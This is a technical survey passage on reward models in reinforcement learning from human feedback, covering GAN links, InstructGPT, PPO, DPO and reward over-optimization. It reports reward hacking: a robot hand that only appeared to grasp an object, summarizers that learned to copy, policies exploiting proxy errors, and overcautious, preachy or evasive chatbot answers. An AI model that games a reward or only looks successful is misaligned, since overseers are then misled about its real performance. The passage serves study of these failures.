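A GAN discriminator needs constant retraining because its correct answer changes whenever the generator does. A reward model's correct answer is what people prefer, which can stay the same throughout training. It still needs new data because the policy reaches situations that earlier comparisons didn't cover, where the model's predictions are guesses. A policy trained to raise those predictions will tend to find the guesses that are too high.

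Christiano and colleagues therefore spread the comparisons over the whole run. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons covered behavior from the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then fell gradually. For Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that recent behavior had enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it no longer trained on the first 2,500.

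New comparisons don't help if people misjudge what they see. One robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The reward model may have predicted people's choices correctly, but the choices were wrong. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### When the preferred output is always the real one

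Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed a GAN whose discriminator compares a real picture with a generated one. She argued that an ordinary discriminator makes no use of the fact that half the pictures in each batch are generated. If the generated pictures become as convincing as the real ones, it may give both kinds a high probability of being real. Her discriminator estimates the probability that the real picture is the more realistic of the two, and this estimate falls as the generated picture improves. She reported more stable training and better pictures than with the standard design.

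If $C$ is the discriminator's score before the sigmoid, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p,\; x_f \sim q}\left[\log \sigma\left(C(x_r) - C(x_f)\right)\right]$$

where $x_r$ is a real picture and $x_f$ a generated one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a dataset in which the real picture wins every comparison.

The best possible scores follow from looking at one pair at a time. Suppose a pair consists of the outputs $x$ and $x'$. The chance that $x$ is the real one is proportional to $p(x)\,q(x')$, and the chance that $x'$ is the real one is proportional to $p(x')\,q(x)$. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability:

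$$\sigma\left(C(x) - C(x')\right) = \frac{p(x)\,q(x')}{p(x)\,q(x') + p(x')\,q(x)}$$

Taking the logit of both sides gives

$$C(x) - C(x') = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \log\frac{p(x')}{q(x')}$$

This holds for every pair if $C(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + k$, where $k$ is any constant. So the optimal score is the log density ratio, like the logit of an ordinary GAN discriminator, but comparisons determine it only up to an added constant. In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow calls estimating this ratio the key approximation mechanism of GANs.

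When A and C from the earlier three-output example appear together, C is the real one with probability $\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.74$. C therefore scores higher than A, as it did with the ordinary discriminator.

Human labels change the result. Suppose people have an underlying score $u$ for each output and choose $x$ over $x'$ with probability $\sigma(u(x) - u(x'))$. The loss is then lowest at $R(x) = u(x) + k$, where $k$ is a constant. This doesn't depend on $p$ or $q$, which only affect which pairs the model is trained on. Once the generator matches the data, a perfect discriminator gives every output the same score, whereas a perfect reward model still ranks the outputs and could be used to train a new policy.

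That result depends on people choosing as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences, and the closest fit depends on which pairs are compared most often. The policy's behavior affects which pairs those are, so it also influences the scores.

Density ratios also appear in recent work on preference data for language models. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives an optimal critic for a different objective. This critic is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability among the chosen answers and its probability in a pool of negative examples. The paper rejects it as impractical, partly because the ratio can become so large that estimates from samples are unstable.

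### Rewarding behavior nobody has demonstrated

A reward model can compare two outputs that both came from the policy. Christiano gives an example of why this matters in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A person stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks only by taking 10 seconds, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. If the robot currently does each half of the time, a discriminator and a human rater would judge its behavior as follows:

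| Behavior | Person | Robot | Density ratio | Rater's likely ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the blocks in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 | Unlimited | First |
| Stacks the blocks in 10 seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Second |
| Pile collapses | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Third |

The person never stacks slowly, so the discriminator classifies slow stacking as the robot's work and gives it the lowest possible score. Failing looks more human than stacking slowly, so a robot trained to fool the discriminator would learn to fail every time. A rater comparing a slow success with a collapsed pile would choose the success, even though nobody has demonstrated it.

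Christiano concluded that falling back on maximization, for instance of a rater's score, is a sensible response. He was still interested in repairing imitation because maximization has its own dangers. A discriminator at least discourages behavior that no person shows, while a reward model does so only if people have compared similar behavior.

A dataset can also contain both kinds of label. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) extended the 2017 method by adding human demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes the extension as assuming that people would always prefer a demonstration to the policy's own behavior. When the reward model compares the two, it is a real-or-fake discriminator. The assumption is reasonable early in training, but the labels become wrong once the policy plays better than the demonstrator.

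### Earlier learning from human feedback

Researchers had trained systems on human judgments for years before 2017. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a system act and gives positive, neutral or negative feedback. A model learns to predict this feedback, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The model was already a critic learned from human judgments, but those judgments were ratings of single actions. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2018 version with a deep network outperformed the people who trained it at the task.

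Ratings can be hard to interpret. COACH, a method from 2017, assumes that people rate an action relative to how well the system currently behaves, so the same action gets less praise as the system improves. Its developers found that methods of this kind converge only if people give the sort of feedback the method assumes. Comparisons probably suffer less from this problem, because asking which of two clips is better means the same thing at every stage of training.

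Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014) had already learned rewards from comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach. The earlier systems were much simpler. Their continuous tasks had at most four degrees of freedom, and their rewards were linear in hand-coded features. They also had people compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect roughly 100 times as many comparisons with less than 10 times as much human time.

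The clips resemble those of Wilson and colleagues (2012), and Christiano and colleagues (2017) say they closely followed that earlier work's way of asking for feedback. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the reward measured the distance to an unknown target policy, and they tested their method only on simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues worked at a larger scale and made the changes to training that deep networks required.

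### How much the 2017 method owes to GANs

Some evidence connects the method to adversarial learning. Christiano was joint first author of the 2016 paper that proved the equivalence between GANs and a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The 2017 paper also draws on GAIL, which had shown that a deep policy could learn from a critic that was still learning. It cites GAIL when explaining why policy gradients suit a reward that changes during training.

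Christiano had also thought about using GANs to train AI systems under human supervision. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another of his Arbital essays, describes its proposal as "essentially an elaboration" of the GAN framework. The essay probably predates the 2017 paper, since it calls that framework recently proposed. In the proposal, a person and an AI system each perform a task, and an evaluator guesses which output is whose. Each tries to produce work that could pass for the other's. The evaluator compares two outputs, as a reward model does, but it still labels them by who produced them.

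*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote with four colleagues, describes a possible remedy for reward hacking that it calls "reminiscent of generative adversarial networks." A reward function usually stays fixed while a capable system looks for ways to exploit it, so the paper suggests making the reward function an agent too. This agent could look for situations that the system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. It would have to be more powerful than the system it checks.

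The 2017 paper's experiments resemble a different part of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the section on scalable oversight. That section proposes training a model to predict rewards that the system sees only occasionally, testing it on Atari games, and then having people supply the rewards for tasks such as robot locomotion. It doesn't mention GANs, and the 2017 method has no adversarial reward agent. The method looks for pairs of clips on which three reward models disagree. This is a much weaker way to find mistakes, because all three models can be wrong about the same clip.

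The citations also count against direct descent from GANs. Christiano et al. say their work follows that of Akrour et al. and Wilson et al. They cite guided cost learning and GAIL as examples of a recent trend toward scaling up reward learning, but they don't cite the original GAN paper or Christiano's own equivalence paper from the previous year. Missing citations can't rule out an influence, but Christiano knew the equivalence result and didn't treat it as a source of the method.

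The reward model's loss and its use of human comparisons came from preference learning. The loss matches that of the relativistic discriminator, but that discriminator appeared a year after the 2017 paper, and the Bradley–Terry model is decades older than either. Adversarial learning's clearest contribution was evidence that a policy can be trained against a critic that keeps changing.

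## Reward models for language models (2019–2023)

Christiano and colleagues kept retraining their reward model while the policy learned from it. OpenAI researchers tried this with language models in 2019, found it hard to manage, and soon switched to reward models that stay fixed while the policy trains. Mistakes in a fixed reward model remain uncorrected when the policy starts to exploit them, so these systems rely heavily on the KL penalty.

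### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their tasks, GPT-2 continued an excerpt from a book. Contractors picked the most cheerful of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Showing four at once saved reading time because contractors had to read each excerpt only once. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four options.

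After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear gain. A pretrained language model can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples, an advantage that most discriminators in the early text GANs lacked.

The results were less encouraging for summarization, where the model mostly learned to copy. After training with 60,000 human labels, it lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred a program that copied the first three sentences to the trained model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

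Copying helped keep summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained by likelihood on reference summaries. But checking for copying is also a quick way to judge summaries, and the researchers suspected that some labelers relied on it. The reward model could predict people's choices well and still train the language model to do the wrong thing, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

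For the summaries, labelers supplied new comparisons throughout training, and the system refitted the reward model 19 times. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained only on comparisons of the original GPT-2's outputs, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. Results varied a lot between runs, and repeating the runs with human labelers was too expensive. For the story continuations, the new comparisons made no difference.

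When everything ran at once, a bug in any one process broke the whole system, and Ziegler and colleagues often discovered poor labeling only after a run had ended. They recommended working in batches instead: collect comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect new comparisons from that policy.

### The three stages

Two later OpenAI projects used this design. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to Reddit summaries, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions of all kinds. InstructGPT's training had three stages:

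1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained on them by likelihood. This is supervised tuning.
2. Contractors ranked several model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on the rankings.
3. The supervised model answered 31,000 other prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a policy gradient method adjusted the supervised model to raise the scores.

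The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model, whose last layer turned its internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then trained the whole network with the Bradley–Terry loss so that preferred answers got higher scores. Since this loss depends only on differences between scores, they could afterward shift all the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

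Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example prevented the overfitting and saved computation, since the reward model processed each answer only once.

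The reinforcement learning stage involves four networks:

| Network | How it starts | What it computes | Does it change in this stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Supervised model | Probabilities for the next token | Yes |
| Reference model | Supervised model | The same probabilities, for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Supervised model with a new last layer, trained on comparisons | One score for a finished answer | No |
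| Value function | Copy of the reward model | A forecast of the reward still to come, at each token | Yes |

The value function starts as a copy of the reward model, but only the reward model defines what counts as a good answer. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value function's parameters separate from the policy's because updates to shared parameters could damage the pretrained policy early in training. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the one with 175 billion. They did this to save computation and because larger reward models sometimes trained unstably, which made them poor starting points for a value function.

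InstructGPT's reward model scores an answer only once it is complete, but the KL penalty applies at every token. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, while the reference model gives them 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are $0.1 \ln 2 \approx 0.069$, zero and $0.1 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.041$. If the reward model scores the answer at 1.5, the total reward is 1.39.

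### Proximal policy optimization

All three projects trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A basic policy gradient method uses each batch of samples for one update. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so it helps to reuse each batch for several updates. But after the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy, and repeated updates on them can change the policy far too much.

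PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. If $A_t$ is the token's advantage, as estimated with the value function, PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability reaches 0.12. A token with a negative advantage earns nothing more once its probability falls to 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of a good token has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so its gradient still raises the probability again.

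Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Reusing samples without any limit averaged −0.39, and clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy from changing too much. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but these moves can add up to a large change over thousands of batches. The KL penalty grows with the policy's distance from the original supervised model, so it discourages such drift throughout the run.

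### What people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, giving the labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

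The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, which people may like for their length alone. Correcting for length reduced the preference for their summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger policy still beat the human-written summaries about 65% of the time.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the answers and rankings, and the policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the largest policy's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and answers. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the original GPT-3. These results include the effect of supervised tuning as well as that of the reward model. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised tuning alone is a better measure of what the later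 stages added.

Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some older benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in likelihood updates on GPT-3's original training text largely fixed this without making people like the answers less. Li and colleagues had also alternated between reinforcement learning and likelihood updates for their adversarial chatbot, but they did so to keep training from breaking down.

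In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other (72.6%). They predicted other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. The labelers put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the reward model had learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the finished system.

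### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues stated its form in 2019, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full derivation. For a single prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

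Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

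Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + r/\beta = \log \pi^* + \log Z$. Substituting this into the minimization leaves

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. For the two-answer generator with scores of 3 and 1 and an even split as the reference, the formula gives odds of $e^{2/\beta}$, which matches the earlier result.

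With $\beta = 1$ and $-E(x)$ as the reward, this form is the combined model that Deng and colleagues built from a frozen language model and a real-or-fake classifier. If the reference gives every output the same probability, the objective reduces to expected cost minus entropy, the objective used in guided cost learning.

The three-output example from the GAN section shows what the penalty does when the critic is frozen. Let the generator be the reference and let the reward be the logarithm of the density ratio, as a perfect discriminator's logit would be. The rewards are then −0.34 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.69 for C. The optimal policy depends on $\beta$:

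| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (stays at the reference) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 0.250 | 0.145 |
| 1 (equals the data) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.373 | 0.331 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $\beta = 1$, the reward exactly corrects the generator's errors. With a weaker penalty, the policy overcorrects. At $\beta = 0.5$, it produces C more often than C appears in the real data, and with almost no penalty it produces only C, the rarest of the three in the data. In a GAN, retraining the discriminator would lower C's score once C became too common. A frozen critic keeps giving C the highest score, so only the penalty stops the policy from producing it every time.

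With human preferences there is no such correct value of $\beta$, because a preference score isn't a density ratio. Developers have to choose $\beta$ by experiment. For the story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL divergence.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the formula as a belief update. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal. Without it, maximizing the reward collapses the language model onto a degenerate distribution.

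One can't compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. PPO only moves the policy toward $\pi^*$. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training samples, the PPO policy still earned much less than this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

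The penalty also keeps text natural regardless of what the reward favors, as a programming error in the 2019 project demonstrated. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which ordinarily would have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the assembly line.

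### Preference labels written by a model

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and researchers need new ones whenever the goal changes. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to label which of two answers was less harmful, but people still labeled helpfulness.

Before the comparisons, the researchers had a helpful chatbot answer provocative prompts, criticize its own answers and rewrite them, then trained a model on the rewritten versions. That model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, the two answers, labeled A and B, and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. Under one principle, the better answer is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

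The label comes from the feedback model's probabilities for the next token. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, rescaling them so they sum to 1 gives a label of 0.75 for A. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 such comparisons and trained an ordinary reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same, so the feedback model never scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

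Fractional labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, and the Bradley–Terry loss may explain why. For a single pair labeled 0.75, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\operatorname{logit}(0.75) \approx 1.1$. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so nothing limits the scores.

Letting the feedback model reason in writing before it answered made its choices more accurate but brought this problem back. The reasoning usually ended by naming an answer, which left probabilities close to 0 or 1. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues clamped the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, which at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.5, whereas a label of 0.99 would multiply them by 99.

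Crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but part of the difference comes from changed instructions rather than the switch from human to AI labels. The people who gave the older labels had tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that," while the crowdworkers in the new tests had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question. With too much training, the new chatbot became preachy and told people who asked about racism or terrorism that they were valued and cared for.

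The method replaces many thousands of human judgments about harm with 16 sentences that anyone can read. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the sentences in a fairly ad hoc way. The effect of each sentence also depends on how the feedback model interprets it.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

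$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is impossible to compute but depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. Putting the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

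$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but the score of an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Fitting these scores to people's choices also trains the policy, without sampling, a value function or PPO.

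In the three-output example, a person who chose according to the log density ratio would prefer C to A 74% of the time (odds of 2.8 to 1). With $\beta = 1$, the loss on that pair is lowest when the ratio of C's probability to its reference value is 2.8 times the same ratio for A. The data distribution meets this condition, since C's probability is twice its reference value (0.2 versus 0.1) and A's is 5/7 of its reference value (0.5 versus 0.7). DPO therefore reaches the same policy as the penalized objective.

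The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight of

$$\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\right), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The weight is close to 1 when the current scores rank the pair wrongly and close to 0 once they clearly rank it correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

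Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices between answers and lead to the same best policy under the penalized objective. "Direct Preference Optimization" proves that DPO can represent one reward function from each group of such equivalent functions, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability.

Like noise-contrastive estimation, DPO trains a classifier that contains the generator. The reference model replaces the noise, and a person's choice between two answers replaces the real-or-fake label. Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon, who co-wrote the DPO paper, had also worked on adversarial imitation, Finn on the equivalence with GANs and Ermon on GAIL.

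In tests on Reddit summarization using the comparisons Stiennon and colleagues had collected, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, according to GPT-4. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's in 58% of cases, though pairs of people agreed on only 65% of these judgments. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a public PPO-trained model to do better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better. None of the models had more than about 6 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that DPO can compete with PPO at that scale, and weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO system.

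Simplicity is a large part of DPO's appeal. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates DPO by noting that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly damage the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that training is more stable.

Unlike PPO, DPO does not score new answers during training. A PPO policy keeps producing answers that nobody has compared, and the reward model scores them, rightly or wrongly. DPO in its original form trains only on the answers in its dataset, which a different model may have written, so it gets no direct judgment of the answers its own policy comes to favor. The 2017 Pong players whose comparisons all dated from the start of training had a similar limitation. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes beyond its dataset compared with an explicit reward model. They also asked whether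 a slight drop in performance late in one of their training runs was an early sign of over-optimization.

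## What fails when a model is optimized against a reward model (2020–2026)

When a policy is optimized against a reward model, the score can keep rising while the quality it stands for falls. This over-optimization has two main causes. In an extrapolation error, the policy produces outputs unlike those people compared, and the reward model scores them too high. The Pong players that learned endless rallies exploited such an error. In a labeling error, the reward model correctly predicts people's choices, but the choices are wrong, as when people approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. New comparisons can correct an extrapolation error but may reinforce a labeling error.

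### How far one can push a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that people eventually liked summaries less as the policy trained harder against its reward model. Measuring that decline in detail takes more human labels than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard and used to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold score to check whether the answers had improved.

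They did this with best-of-n and with PPO. Under both methods, the proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is 0 for the initial generator, $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model.

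For best-of-n, the divergence follows from $n$ alone. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than a given one. For a single sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples it has density $n u^{n-1}$, which makes the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

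because the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$. The fitted coefficients vary with the reward model, so take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ purely as an illustration:

| Samples | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

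The peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, here at 148 samples. Drawing 60,000 samples would take about 400 times as much compute and give worse answers, and the proxy's score would not show the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

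The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is 1.36 at $d = 2.72$. In the experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. The same divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods.

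Larger reward models withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across reward model sizes for reinforcement learning, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but repeating a small dataset four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

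The KL penalty, part of the standard recipe, made the gold score level off earlier, but policies at the same distance from the initial model had the same gold score with or without it. In this setting, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran most of their PPO experiments without the penalty.

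### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

Some disappointment is unavoidable with any noisy score. Suppose the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both follow a bell curve around zero, and both have the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1, because selecting high scores selects lucky noise as well as quality. In general, the expected gold score is the proxy score times

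$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

This fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this sort can make the gold score rise less than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extrapolation errors. For instance, if longer answers are always better within the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. A policy trained on it can then produce answers so long that more text no longer helps.

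One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge," which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored that sentence 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model was wrong about the riddle too. The curves show how far a proxy's scores differ from those of the model that labeled its data, but not how far that model's scores differ from human judgments.

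Methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues had wondered whether a late drop in a DPO run was a sign of over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

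Newer reward models have not eliminated this problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) compares reward models during training on mathematics problems, using the share of correct final answers as the gold score. One of them, InfoRM, was designed to prevent reward hacking, but the gap between its predictions and the real accuracy widened during training, and the resulting policy performed unexpectedly poorly.

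### Training a fresh policy on a finished reward model

A reward model that accurately represents a task should be able to train a new policy from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the method of Christiano and colleagues. The researchers trained a reward model and a policy together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a second policy from random parameters. A program supplied the comparisons, so they could grade both policies by the true reward.

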